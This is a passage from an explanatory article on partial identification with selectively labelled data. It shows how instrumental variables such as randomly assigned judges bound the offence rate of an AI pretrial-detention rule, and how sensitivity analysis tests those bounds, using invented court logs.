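It might seem necessary to check every possible filling-in, but Liu and colleagues prove that one is enough. The analyst assumes that the current algorithm is right about everyone whose outcome is missing: anyone it would detain would have offended, and anyone it would release would not. Writing a* for the current algorithm, a for any challenger, e_g for the error rate in group g, λ for any filling-in and λ* for this one, they show that

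e_g(a*; λ) − e_g(a; λ) ≥ e_g(a*; λ*) − e_g(a; λ*)

holds for both groups. A challenger's advantage is therefore never smaller than it is under λ*. If it has fewer errors in both groups even when every missing outcome favours the current algorithm, it has fewer errors whatever the truth is.

Suppose the court already uses the AI rule from the invented log, which detains all 300 people in the high-risk group. Officials had released 100 of them, and 60 of those stayed out of trouble. A challenger that released the whole group would correct the rule's mistake of detaining those 60. But in the worst case for the challenger, all 200 people whom officials detained would have got into trouble, as 40 of the released people did, and it would make 240 new mistakes. We therefore can't conclude from the log that the challenger is better than the current rule.

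A finer distinction can change this. Suppose 80 of the 300 faced only old, minor charges, and officials had released 60 of them, 50 of whom did not offend. A challenger that released all 80 and otherwise copied the rule would correct 50 mistakes. At worst it would make 30 new ones, from the 10 who did offend and the 20 whose outcomes are missing. So it would make at least 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 defendants. If the 80 were split evenly between two groups of 500, with the same record in each, the challenger would reduce each group's error rate by at least two percentage points and leave the gap in detention rates unchanged.

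Changing the decision for one kind of person is certain to reduce errors only if the current algorithm is known to be wrong about more than half of all the people of that kind, including those with missing outcomes. Here it is known to be wrong about 50 out of 80. If officials had released 40 or fewer of them, there would have been no proof that the change reduces errors, however well those people had behaved. For the same reason, officials who always detain the people an algorithm says to detain never collect any evidence that those detentions were unnecessary.

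### What this means for a legal claim

Liu and colleagues also show that there are only two possibilities. Either some filling-in puts the current algorithm on the frontier, or a single challenger reduces both groups' error rates under every filling-in without widening the gap in decisions. It might have been that each filling-in called for a different challenger, which would have left a claimant with no particular alternative to propose. Instead, they give a formula for one, and it doesn't use group membership as an input. Its guaranteed improvement is

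J* = max over a of the smallest value of e_g(a*; λ) − e_g(a; λ)

where the maximum is over all algorithms with no larger a gap than the current one, and the smallest value is over both groups and every filling-in. In the example, J* is two percentage points.

If J* is positive, an organisation cannot defend its algorithm by saying that it might prove efficient if the missing outcomes were known. If J* is zero, some possible set of missing outcomes would make the algorithm efficient, so the claimant has no proof that holds for every possible set. But the organisation has not shown that its algorithm is efficient. The result of a case could then depend on who has the burden of proof, or on what further assumptions the parties can justify.

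A positive J* may not be enough for the claimant, because the challenger might be more accurate but no less discriminatory. Liu and colleagues count such an algorithm as a less discriminatory alternative, but they describe the law as requiring less discriminatory impact. This requirement is easy to check from the log, at least for the gap in decisions.

They also describe the set of all results that would be on the frontier under at least one way of filling in the missing information. Two points in this set may depend on incompatible assumptions about the same people, so an organisation shouldn't assume that all the trade-offs in the set are available at once.

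The no-assumption results apply to yes-or-no outcomes, with both kinds of mistake weighted equally and fairness measured by the gap in decisions. The log must contain some recorded offenders and some recorded non-offenders among every kind of defendant, which rules out any kind of defendant officials never release. The results also assume unlimited data. As of their October 2026 draft, Liu and colleagues are still developing a statistical test to tell from a finite sample whether J* is positive.

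## How an instrumental variable narrows the bounds

The AI rule does better than the officials if m, the number of would-be offenders among the 100 people whom only the rule would release, is below 40. Nothing so far limits m, because officials detained all 100. But if the court assigns cases to officials at random, these people were detained partly by chance. A lenient official would have released some of those whom a strict official detained, and the lenient official's caseload contains similar people whose outcomes are on record.

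*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses the official who receives each case as an instrumental variable, or instrument, Z. An instrument affects the past decision, is unrelated to the hidden factors, and affects the outcome only through the decision.

### Relevance, independence and exclusion

Relevance means that Z affects D, so some officials release people with the same recorded characteristics more often than other officials do. An analyst can check this by comparing release rates in the log.

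Independence means that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, Z is unrelated to the hidden factors and the potential outcomes:

Z ⊥ (U, Y(1)) | X

Random assignment of cases means that no official gets more would-be offenders than another, except by chance. Many courts randomise only among cases that reach the same courthouse in the same period, so X must include the courthouse and the period.

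Exclusion means that the official affects the outcome only by releasing or detaining the defendant. A lottery does not ensure this. Chen and colleagues argue that exclusion holds automatically with selective labels, because the recorded outcome of anyone released is their true outcome. Their argument holds only if a released defendant would behave the same way whoever released them. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* points out that judges can also set fees or terms of probation, which may change what defendants do.

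### One interval from each official

The AI rule releases all 700 people in the low-risk group and nobody else. Let r be the share of that group who would offend if released. The rule's offence rate is then V(π) = 0.7r.

Now consider only the low-risk defendants who went to official z, and let r_z be the share of them who would offend if released. With every probability taken within the low-risk group, the no-assumption bounds for this one caseload are

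P(D = 1, Y = 1 | z) ≤ r_z ≤ P(D = 1, Y = 1 | z) + P(D = 0 | z)

The instrument comes in at the next step. Since chance decided who went to which official, r_z must be the same number, r, for all of them. A value of r that is possible for one official and impossible for another is therefore impossible, and only values inside every interval survive:

max over z of P(D = 1, Y = 1 | z) ≤ r ≤ min over z of [P(D = 1, Y = 1 | z) + P(D = 0 | z)]

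These are called intersection bounds. James Robins (1989) and Charles Manski (1990) derived them independently. If no value lies within all of the bounds, at least one of the conditions is false.

Suppose two officials split the low-risk cases equally, 350 each. The table shows two ways their decisions could produce the same log of 600 releases and 60 offences. The officials differ a lot in leniency in the first version and only a little in the second.

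| Version | Official | Released | Offended | Detained | Range for r | Range for the rule's offence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong instrument | Lenient | 340 | 38 | 10 | 10.9% to 13.7% | 7.6% to 9.6% |
| Strong instrument | Strict | 260 | 22 | 90 | 6.3% to 32.0% | 4.4% to 22.4% |
| Weak instrument | Lenient | 310 | 33 | 40 | 9.4% to 20.9% | 6.6% to 14.6% |
| Weak instrument | Strict | 290 | 27 | 60 | 7.7% to 24.9% | 5.4% to 17.4% |

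In both versions, the lenient official's interval lies inside the strict official's, so the intersection is the lenient official's interval. With the strong instrument, the rule's offence rate is between 7.6% and 9.6%. The officials' rate is 10%, so the rule is better by at least 0.4 percentage points. With the weak instrument, the rule's offence rate is between 6.6% and 14.6%, so the rule could be better or worse. These calculations treat the counts as exact shares of a very large population. With only 350 real cases per official, chance could easily produce an error larger than 0.4 points.

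The strong instrument narrows the possible values of m from 0–100 to 16–36. All of these values are below 40, so the rule also does better than the officials on accuracy and on the other measures in the earlier comparison.

The officials had useful private information. Of the people they released from the low-risk group, 10% offended, while between 16% and 36% of the 100 they detained would have. Still, at least 64 of those 100 detentions were unnecessary. The instrument also rules out the 7% estimate that assumed ignorability, since that estimate needs m to be 10, and it could not have been ruled out from any log without an instrument.

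### How much uncertainty is left

The intersection can never be wider than the narrowest interval, and the narrowest interval belongs to the official who detained the fewest people. So:

width of the range for V(π) ≤ P(π(X) = 1) · min over z of P(D = 0 | π(X) = 1, z)

The width of the bounds is at most the share of people whom the rule would release but the most lenient official would detain. With the strong instrument, that official detained 10 of the 350 people the rule would release, so the width is 0.7 × 10/350, or two percentage points. With the weak instrument, it is 0.7 × 40/350, or eight points. Without an instrument, it was ten points.

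If the lenient official had released all 350, the range would have shrunk to a single value, because that caseload would have been an unplanned randomised trial of the AI rule's decisions for the low-risk group.

The width of the range depends more on how many people the lenient official detains than on how far the two officials differ. If the weak version's strict official had released only 100 people, the officials would have differed far more, but the lenient one would still have detained 40, and the range could still have been eight points wide. A high overall release rate also does nothing to narrow this range if the official often releases defendants facing serious charges but is as strict as anyone with the low-risk group.

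### Why IV monotonicity does not help

Researchers who use judges as an instrument usually want a different quantity, the average effect of release on people whose release depends on which judge they get. Their standard method is two-stage least squares. To interpret its estimate as this average effect, they usually assume IV monotonicity, which means that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. In effect, judges must rank defendants in the same order and differ only in how many they would release.

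This assumption is often hard to believe. According to *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, judges may differ in skill and in which crimes worry them most, and statistical tests frequently reject the assumption. Direct evidence from panels where several judges rule on the same case also contradicts it.

The intersection bounds don't use IV monotonicity, and adding it would not narrow them. To prove this, let I(z) be the interval for r from official z's caseload, and let z* be the most lenient official.

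1. Suppose IV monotonicity holds. Then everyone whom z* would detain, all the other officials would detain too. No caseload contains any information about how these people would behave if released, so their offence rate could be anything from 0 to 1. The identified set is therefore the whole of I(z*).
2. Without IV monotonicity, the identified set is the intersection of all the intervals. The intersection lies inside I(z*), because I(z*) is one of them.
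3. An extra assumption can remove values from an identified set but never add any. So I(z*), the set with the assumption, lies inside the intersection, the set without it.

Each set lies inside the other, so they are the same.

Counting gives the same bounds. In the strong version, IV monotonicity means that the lenient official would release everyone the strict one would, plus 80 more people per 350. The lenient official's caseload had 16 more offences, so 16 of those 80 people, or 20%, would offend if released. Neither official would release the remaining 10 people in each caseload, and we don't know how many of these 20 would offend. So m is at least 16 and at most 36.

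The proof works because detention has a known outcome and the rule releases everyone in the group. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* shows that either feature alone can be enough. If detained people cannot offend, IV monotonicity does not narrow the bounds for any policy that releases everyone currently released and adds more people. If both outcomes are unknown, monotonicity still does not narrow the bounds as long as the policy releases at least everyone the most lenient official would release.

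The bounds can be narrower when IV monotonicity is false. Suppose both officials released 300 of their 350 low-risk defendants, but 35 of one official's offended and only 25 of the other's. Either caseload alone gives a range ten points wide for the rule's offence rate, 7% to 17% for one and 5% to 15% for the other. The intersection is 7% to 15%. Under IV monotonicity, officials with equal release rates would release the same people and see the same number of offences, so these two must have disagreed about whom to release. Each caseload therefore contains outcomes for some of the people the other official would have detained. An analyst who assumed IV monotonicity here and used only one official's interval would report an unnecessarily wide range.

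### Methods that give a single number

Chen and colleagues also set out what it would take to get one answer instead of a range. The formula is

P(Y(1) = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

With two officials, this is the difference in their offence counts divided by the difference in how many people they released. In the strong version it gives (38 − 22) / (340 − 260), or 20%, which would make the rule's offence rate 14%.

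But the bounds already cap the rule's rate at 9.6%. The formula is wrong here because it also requires "no unmeasured common effect modifiers", an assumption that fails in this example. Roughly, the hidden factors that change how much the choice of official affects release must be unrelated to the hidden factors that make someone risky. This holds if, for example, officials have different baseline release rates but all adjust them by the same amount for a given hidden factor. In the strong version, the extra people whom the lenient official released were riskier than the group as a whole, so the formula wrongly applies their 20% rate to everyone.

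Chen and colleagues think the assumption is often implausible. They also tested the two approaches on 10,459 home loan applications with known repayment outcomes, hiding some of the outcomes according to the decisions of ten simulated loan officers. Classifiers trained with the bounds were more accurate than those trained with the formula, even in the simulations where the formula's assumption was true. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the ratio is hard to estimate.

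Contraction, from *The Selective Labels Problem*, is an older way to get a single number. The analyst starts with the people whom the most lenient official released, then removes those the model ranks as riskiest until the number left equals the number the model would release. The estimate is the number of offences among those who remain, divided by the size of the official's whole caseload.

To try this on the invented log, suppose each official also received 150 people from the high-risk group and released 50 of them, 20 of whom offended. In the strong version, the lenient official then released 390 out of 500. The AI rule would release 350, so contraction removes 40 people, all from the high-risk group, and leaves 340 low-risk people and 10 high-risk ones. There were 38 offences among the 340. If the model cannot rank people within the high-risk group, we should expect about four more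 among the 10. The estimate is 42 offences out of 500 people, or 8.4%.

Contraction uses those 10 high-risk people, whom the AI rule would not release, as substitutes for the 10 low-risk people whom the lenient official detained and whose outcomes are missing. This amounts to guessing that four of those low-risk people would have offended, which is a counterfactual inference, although contraction was presented as a way to avoid one. The log is consistent with any number from 0 to 10, so the bounds run from 7.6% to 9.6%, and contraction gives a single estimate within that range.

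For a rule that releases everyone below a risk threshold, contraction uses one substitute for each missing outcome, so its estimate always falls inside the most lenient official's interval. But the estimate doesn't show how wide that interval is. In the weak version, contraction needs 40 substitutes, about 16 of whom offended, and gives an estimate of 49 out of 500, or 9.8%. A court might conclude that the rule is slightly better than its officials, even though the log is consistent with any rate from 6.6% to 14.6%.

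When two officials tie for most lenient, the result can also depend on an arbitrary choice between their caseloads. In the case where the two officials each released 300 low-risk people, contraction gives 11% with one caseload and 9% with the other, on either side of the officials' 10%. Contraction also cannot evaluate a rule that releases a larger share of people than the most lenient official did.

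### More covariates and more officials

Recording more about each defendant did not narrow the bounds on a given rule when there was no instrument, but it can when there is one, because officials may differ in which kinds of people they treat leniently.

Suppose that in the weak version, 175 of each official's 350 low-risk defendants were over 30 and 175 were younger. The table splits the decisions by age.

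| Age group | Official | Released | Offended | Detained | Possible offenders if all 175 were released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 | Lenient overall | 170 | 15 | 5 | 15 to 20 |
| Over 30 | Strict overall | 120 | 7 | 55 | 7 to 62 |
| 30 or under | Lenient overall | 140 | 18 | 35 | 18 to 53 |
| 30 or under | Strict overall | 170 | 20 | 5 | 20 to 25 |

The official who is stricter overall is more lenient with young defendants. If we intersect the officials' bounds within each age group, there are 15 to 20 would-be offenders among 175 older defendants and 20 to 25 among 175 younger ones. Adding these gives 35 to 45 out of 350, so the AI rule's offence rate is between 7% and 9%. The instrument was too weak to show whether the rule was better than the officials until we applied it within age groups, which shows that it is. The rule has not changed and doesn't use age.

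Splitting the data into groups can narrow the range but never widen it, because the analyst can choose the most informative official for each group instead of using one official for everyone. *Adding covariates to bounds* (2025) proves that the same is true of the Balke–Pearl bounds, a sharper kind of bound for cases where both outcomes are unknown. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (Levis, Bonvini and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use these bounds when the instrument is as good as random only among people with the same covariates.

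Each additional official narrows the interval in the same way or leaves it unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any number of officials, the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound within each kind of case are sharp bounds on the risk for that kind. In practice, an official who has handled only a few cases of a given kind may look very lenient by chance, and the method tends to select these officials' bounds.

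For more complicated policies, the bounds can be hard to compute when there are many officials. A common approach lists every possible type of defendant, where a type specifies what each official would decide now and under the new policy. That makes four possibilities per official, so 30 officials give about 10¹⁸ types. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* avoids the list by using the fact that each case in the log goes to only one official. The data therefore depend only on how each official's decisions relate to the outcomes, not on how the officials' decisions relate to each other. The bounds come from a linear program whose size grows in proportion to the number of officials.

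### When both outcomes are unknown

For decisions like money bail, the no-assumption range for the gain from switching rules always includes zero. An instrument can narrow the range enough to exclude zero. The lottery gives all the officials similar defendants, so if bail affected no one, every official's defendants would miss court at the same rate. If the rates differ, bail must affect someone.

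Consider two officials, A and B, who each receive 100 defendants at random.

| Official | No bail, missed court | No bail, appeared | Bail set, missed court | Bail set, appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 2 | 48 |
| B | 4 | 46 | 6 | 44 |

The intersection bounds are computed separately for each potential outcome. Between 40% and 54% of defendants would miss court if nobody had to pay bail, and between 6% and 52% would if everybody did. So releasing everyone without bail, instead of setting bail for everyone, could change the rate of missed court dates by between −12 and +48 percentage points.

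We can narrow the bounds further by comparing similar defendants across the two caseloads. Forty of A's 100 defendants missed court after release without bail. B's caseload must contain about 40 people like them, who would miss court without bail. But only 10 of B's defendants missed court, so B must have set bail for at least 30 of those 40, and they must have appeared. At least 30% of defendants, then, would miss court without bail but appear with it.

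Some people might react the other way and miss court only if they have to pay. In A's caseload, anyone like this either went without bail and appeared, or had bail set and missed court. Only 12 people fit either description. Releasing everyone without bail therefore raises the rate of missed court dates by at least 30 − 12 = 18 points, which narrows the range to +18 to +48.

Balke and Pearl (2013) turn this kind of reasoning into a general procedure in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, first published in 1994. With two officials, each person has one of four decision patterns: no bail from either, no bail only from A, no bail only from B, or bail from both. Each person also has one of four outcome patterns: missing court with or without bail, attending with or without bail, missing court only without bail, or missing court only with bail. The shares of the resulting 16 types are unknown, but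 they have to add up to the shares in the log. A linear program finds the highest and lowest average effects consistent with the log.

For two officials and a yes-or-no outcome, it is possible to solve the program once and for all. *IV-ICL* (2026) states the result: the lower bound is the largest of eight expressions, and the upper bound is the smallest of eight others. Four of the lower expressions give the intersection bound. The other four combine the caseloads as we just did. The one that applies here is

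P(Y = 1, D = 1 | A) − P(Y = 1 | B) − P(Y = 0, D = 1 | A) − P(Y = 1, D = 0 | A) = 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.18

where D = 1 is release without bail and Y = 1 is missing court.

The intersection bounds of Robins and Manski are sharp if we assume only that the average of each potential outcome is the same for every official. Balke and Pearl call these bounds "not tight" because they also assume that the combination of a person's potential outcomes and the officials' likely decisions is unrelated to which official gets the case. A court that really does assign cases by lottery can assume this too, and should use the narrower Balke–Pearl bounds.

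The gain is often small or zero. In the example, both officials release half of their defendants without bail, but they choose very different people, and A chooses extremely badly. Under IV monotonicity, the extra expressions never narrow the bounds, and *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (2026) gives the simpler formula with four expressions on each side. *On the Identifying Power of Generalized Monotonicity for Average Treatment Effects* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier conclusion about monotonicity to outcomes with several values, more than two possible decisions and any number of officials. Assuming a general form of monotonicity doesn't narrow the bounds on average outcomes or average effects, as long as that form is consistent with the data.

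Monotonicity can still help when the analyst bounds other quantities or combines it with other assumptions, such as that bail never makes anyone more likely to miss court.

Bai and colleagues also give a formula for the width of the range when monotonicity holds. For the effect of one decision compared with another, the width is the smallest share of people for whom any official did not choose the first decision, plus the smallest share for whom any official did not choose the second. If the strong instrument's officials had been setting bail instead of detaining people, the width would be 10/350 + 260/350, or 77 percentage points. The range would be this wide because neither official set bail for nearly everyone, although one hardly ever set it.

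A rule that treats different people differently is easier to evaluate. To evaluate a rule that waives bail for the low-risk group and sets it for the high-risk group, a court needs an official who is very lenient with the first group and one who is very strict with the second. Strict officials are as useful as lenient ones in the money bail case, although they were of little use when detained people could not offend.

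### Sharp formulas in recent work

Balke and Pearl's eight expressions apply to outcomes with two values. *Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds* (Boushehrian, Badri and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is in general no short formula for sharp bounds on the average effect when the outcome can take more values, such as the number of hearings a defendant misses. The number of expressions needed grows exponentially with the number of values, so any formula with far fewer must sometimes give a range that is too wide. The paper's software generates all the expressions for a two-valued instrument in milliseconds, so the formula's length is less of a problem in practice.

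None of this is necessary for selective labels, where one outcome is known, because the intersection bounds remain a single maximum and a single minimum no matter how many officials there are.

Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Partial Identification of Policy-Relevant Treatment Effects with Instrumental Variables via Optimal Transport*, derive sharp formulas for policies that change people's chances of treatment, such as a subsidy for mosquito nets. They assume IV monotonicity and that the new policy leaves the ranking of people unchanged, so that those closest to buying a net at the old price are the first to buy one at the new price. The ranking assumption matters for a policy under which officials must release 10% more people but can choose whom. It isn't needed for an AI rule that releases everyone of a given kind, because nobody has to predict which of them will be released.

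An analyst can also combine an instrument with a limit on how much the hidden factors matter. Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, describe an imaginary trial in which 70% of people assigned to a treatment and 30% of those assigned to the control group take the treatment. The instrument alone puts the average effect between −11.8 and +48.2 percentage points. They then add a sensitivity parameter, Λ, which the analyst chooses. Within each group, knowing how someone would respond can multiply or divide the odds that they took the treatment by at most Λ. If Λ is 1, there are no hidden factors.

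With Λ at 1.6 and no use of the instrument's independence, the range is −4.7 to +32.1 points. This lies entirely inside the range from the instrument alone, so intersecting the two would not narrow it. But when Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen impose both restrictions at once, the range shrinks to between +13.1 and +29.3 points. The two groups must then have the same average potential outcomes while each respects the limit on hidden factors, which rules out values that neither restriction excludes alone. The range does not reach zero until Λ is about 3.2. If the instrument is valid, values of Λ below 1.375 contradict the data, so hidden factors must have been present in that trial, as in the strong version of the invented log.

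## What happens when the instrument's assumptions fail

With the strong instrument, the AI rule's offence rate was between 7.6% and 9.6%, below the officials' 10%. That calculation assumes that the same share of each official's low-risk defendants would offend if released. This is false if the officials treat released defendants differently, which violates exclusion, or if they receive different kinds of defendants, which violates independence. A failure of relevance is less serious, because it leaves the bounds wide but valid.

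### When officials do more than release or detain

Judges usually make more than one decision about a defendant. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) mentions fines, community service and sentence length, all of which can affect what the defendant does later. Some bail judges also decide whether a defendant gets a public defender, an example from *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025). Similarly, a doctor who orders more tests may also prescribe more drugs, and so affect a patient's later health through both the tests and the drugs.

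Suppose the lenient official makes up for releasing more people by ordering close supervision, which prevents 10 offences among the 340 low-risk defendants released. The log contains 38 offences, but without the supervision there would have been 48. If the court adopted the AI rule and dropped the supervision, the offence rate would be between 9.6% and 11.6%. The range calculated from the log is two percentage points too low, and it wrongly implies that the rule is certain to do better than the officials. If the supervision had provoked offences instead of preventing them, the range would be too high.

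With many officials, the range is usually too narrow, because the highest lower bound may come from an official whose conditions increase offending and the lowest upper bound from one whose conditions reduce it. According to Chyn and colleagues, the two-stage least squares estimate remains valid if the officials' other influences on outcomes are unrelated to their leniency. Intersection bounds can still be wrong in that case, because they depend on the most extreme officials and not on an average.

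If the log records the other decisions, an analyst can check whether some officials order supervision more often than others. If they do, the analyst can treat supervised release as a separate decision. The outcome of unsupervised release is then unseen for everyone released under supervision, so the range gets wider, but it no longer relies on a false assumption. Nobody can make this correction for things the log omits, such as a judge's stern warning.

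The AI rule must also satisfy a form of exclusion. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* points out that a new release policy might weaken deterrence and so increase crime even among people whose release decision stayed the same. Comparing past officials cannot reveal this effect, because none of them worked under the new policy.

### When the caseloads differ

Few courts assign every case by a single lottery. Chyn and colleagues study bail hearings in Miami-Dade County, Florida, where one judge hears weekday cases and a rotating group hears weekend cases. They therefore use only weekend hearings and compare judges within the same court, year and day of the week. That leaves 91,282 cases and 146 judges. Defendants usually get a judge within 24 hours of arrest, so there is little time for anyone to steer a case to a particular judge.

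Ignoring the shift can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 8% of low-risk defendants on the day shift would offend if released, and 22% of those on the night shift. The lenient official handled 250 day cases and 100 night cases, and the strict official handled 100 day cases and 250 night cases. The lenient official's caseload then contains 20 + 22 = 42 defendants who would offend, and the strict official's contains 8 + 55 = 63.

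Both numbers are compatible with the strong-instrument log. But the AI rule would release all 105 of these people, so its offence rate is 10.5%, which is outside the supposed range of 7.6% to 9.6% and worse than the officials' 10%. To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to intersect the officials' intervals within each shift and then combine the shifts. If only one official works a shift, like Miami's weekdays, there is only one interval for that shift, so intersection can't narrow it.

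Steering can also happen within a shift. If a clerk sends the most worrying defendants to the strict official, the lenient official's caseload is unusually safe and the AI rule looks better than it is. The rule looks worse than it is if defence lawyers get their riskiest clients in front of the lenient official.

An analyst can look for steering by comparing the recorded characteristics of the officials' caseloads, such as age and prior arrests. Chyn and colleagues describe two versions of this balance test. One relates the characteristics to officials' release rates, and is better at detecting whether lenient officials get safer cases. The other compares caseloads official by official, and can also detect differences unrelated to leniency. An analyst using intersection bounds needs the second version, since one unusual caseload can determine an end of the range. Even perfect balance on recorded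 characteristics doesn't rule out steering, because a clerk may steer cases based on something nobody wrote down.

### When the officials barely differ

If each official had released 300 of their 350 low-risk defendants and 30 of those 300 had offended, both intervals would put the rule's offence rate between 6% and 16%. That range is still correct, but it is only the same as the range without an instrument.

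Two-stage least squares can also go wrong when many officials have similar release rates. Unlike the bounds, it divides by a measure of how much those rates differ. In that situation, its estimate moves towards the biased answer that an ordinary regression would give. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) explain in *Leniency Designs* that this happens because each defendant's own release decision helps determine the official's measured leniency.

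To check relevance, an analyst should compare release rates among the people the rule would release, not among all defendants. Even equal rates do not prove the instrument is useless, as the earlier example with 35 and 25 offences showed.

### Intervals that do not overlap

Some failures of exclusion or independence are visible in the log. Suppose 55 of the 260 low-risk defendants the strict official released had offended, instead of 22. The share of low-risk defendants who would offend if released would then be between 15.7% and 41.4% in the strict official's caseload, and between 10.9% and 13.7% in the lenient official's. These ranges don't overlap, so the caseloads cannot be interchangeable.

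For any two officials z and z′, the check is:

P(D = 1, Y = 1 | z) + P(D = 1, Y = 0 | z′) ≤ 1

The first probability covers people who offended after release, and the second covers people who did not. If the assumptions hold, nobody can belong to both groups, so the two shares cannot add up to more than 100%. Here they are 55/350 and 302/350, which add up to 102%. Kaido and Ponomarev (2025), in *Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models*, build a general method for testing assumptions from incompatible events like these.

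The check gets harder when neither potential outcome is known in advance. Kaido and Ponomarev show that simple inequalities of this kind can miss violations for some instruments with more than two values. According to Boushehrian and colleagues, a complete set of inequalities grows exponentially with the number of outcome values, as does the formula for sharp bounds.

Many published tests also assume IV monotonicity, which the intersection bounds do not need. Under that assumption, the strict official's caseload could not contain more offences than the lenient official's 38. A log with 39 to 48 offences would therefore fail a test that includes IV monotonicity but pass the check above. Coulibaly and colleagues apply a joint test to Philadelphia court data and reject the usual assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. This may be because judges rank defendants differently,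 which would violate monotonicity but leave the intersection bounds valid.

Passing the check does not prove that the instrument is valid. In the example with day and night shifts, the intervals overlap because the log is unchanged, yet the bounds are wrong. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) warns against treating a pass as evidence of validity, even with a large dataset. The check is also unlikely to catch a problem when one official detains many people, because that official's interval is wide enough to overlap almost any other. It cannot detect a problem that affects all the officials equally. If both officials ordered supervision that the court later dropped, their intervals could match exactly and both be too low.

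A very narrow range can be a warning that the instrument's assumptions are wrong, because the bounds tend to narrow as the data come closer to contradicting those assumptions. If the strict official's caseload had contained 45 offences, the AI rule's offence rate would be between 9.0% and 9.6%. That looks more precise than the original range, but with 48 offences only one value would fit the assumptions, and with 49 none would.

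*Bounding the average causal effect in Mendelian randomisation studies* uses genetic variants as instruments to study whether drinking in pregnancy affects attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in children. Bounds from one variant at a time were barely narrower than the no-assumption bounds. In one of two groups of families, the bounds narrowed as more variants were assumed to be jointly valid, sometimes enough to show the direction of the effect. But the data contradicted the strongest assumption, that all 11 were valid. In the other group, far fewer combinations could be assumed valid without contradicting the data.

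When the intervals do not overlap, the data do not show which assumption failed. In *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*, Masten and Poirier (2018) argue that a researcher can then weaken the assumptions, because sufficiently weak assumptions are never rejected. This is their reply to the common excuse for ignoring such a result, that a large enough sample will reject any model.

### Letting the caseloads differ a little

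*Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2026) shows that failures of exclusion and independence are mathematically equivalent. Either failure makes the share of people who would offend if released vary from one official to another, so the analyst can use one number to limit both.

Let r_L be that share in the lenient official's low-risk caseload and r_S the share in the strict official's. Instead of requiring them to be equal, suppose they differ by at most δ:

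|r_L − r_S| ≤ δ

Each official handled half of the low-risk group, which is 70% of all defendants, so the AI rule's offence rate is:

V(π) = 0.35 · (r_L + r_S)

If exclusion fails, this is the rate when each official keeps setting the same conditions for released defendants as before.

The lenient official's interval still limits r_L to between 10.9% and 13.7%. The highest possible rate comes from setting r_L to 13.7% and r_S to δ more than that. The lowest comes from setting r_L to 10.9% and r_S to δ less. So:

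7.6% − 0.35δ ≤ V(π) ≤ 9.6% + 0.35δ

If δ is two percentage points, the range is 6.9% to 10.3%, and the AI rule could be better or worse than the officials.

The breakdown value is the δ at which the upper bound reaches the officials' 10%. This happens when 0.35δ equals 0.4 points, so δ is about 1.1 points. The conclusion that the rule is better therefore no longer holds if the strict official's caseload contains four more would-be offenders out of 350 than the lenient official's. Chance could easily produce that difference, so a court should not adopt the rule based on this instrument alone.

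The formula holds only while r_S stays inside the strict official's own interval. The lower bound stops falling when δ reaches 4.6 points, and the upper bound stops rising at 18.3 points. At that point the range is 6% to 16%, the same as without the instrument.

Diegert and colleagues generalise this calculation to other ways of measuring the departure, including limits on odds like the sensitivity parameter Λ. They apply it to a study that used opening-weekend weather as an instrument for early audiences, to test whether people see a film because others have. The effect was positive if the instrument was valid, but fairly small departures made that conclusion uncertain. *Sensitivity Analysis for Instrumental Variables Under Joint Relaxations of Monotonicity and Independence* (2026) relaxes IV monotonicity at the same time, for analysts whose methods depend on it.

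The same approach also works for the log with 55 offences. The intervals are two points apart, so the assumptions fit the data again once δ is at least two points. Masten and Poirier call this smallest sufficient relaxation the falsification point. They suggest reporting the values it allows, because the analyst then doesn't have to choose δ. Here, the only value it allows for the AI rule's offence rate is 10.3%.

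That 10.3% is much less certain than it looks. It is a single number only because the assumptions barely fit the data, and there is no reason to think the true difference between the caseloads is the smallest possible. Without the instrument, the range for that log is 9.3% to 19.3%. Showing how the range grows as δ increases is safer, and Masten and Poirier also recommend it.

### Replacing equality with an order

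Sometimes an analyst knows which caseload is riskier but not by how much. Charles Manski and John Pepper introduced monotone instrumental variables in 2000 for this kind of case. The assumption is that the average potential outcome never falls as the instrument increases:

E[Y(1) | Z = u₂] ≥ E[Y(1) | Z = u₁] whenever u₂ ≥ u₁

This assumption concerns how risky the officials' caseloads are. Despite its name, it is unrelated to IV monotonicity, which concerns whom the officials would release.

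*More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2008) gives the sharp bounds. Each group's lower bound is the highest no-assumption lower bound among that group and all groups no riskier. Its upper bound is the lowest no-assumption upper bound among that group and all groups at least as risky. The analyst then averages these bounds over the groups.

The table applies this to the two officials in the original strong-instrument log, alongside the other assumptions.

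| Assumption about the low-risk caseloads | AI rule's offence rate | Better than the officials' 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Equally risky | 7.6% to 9.6% | Yes |
| Differ by at most two points | 6.9% to 10.3% | Unclear |
| Lenient official's is at least as risky | 6.0% to 9.6% | Yes |
| Strict official's is at least as risky | 7.6% to 16.0% | Unclear |
| None | 6.0% to 16.0% | Unclear |

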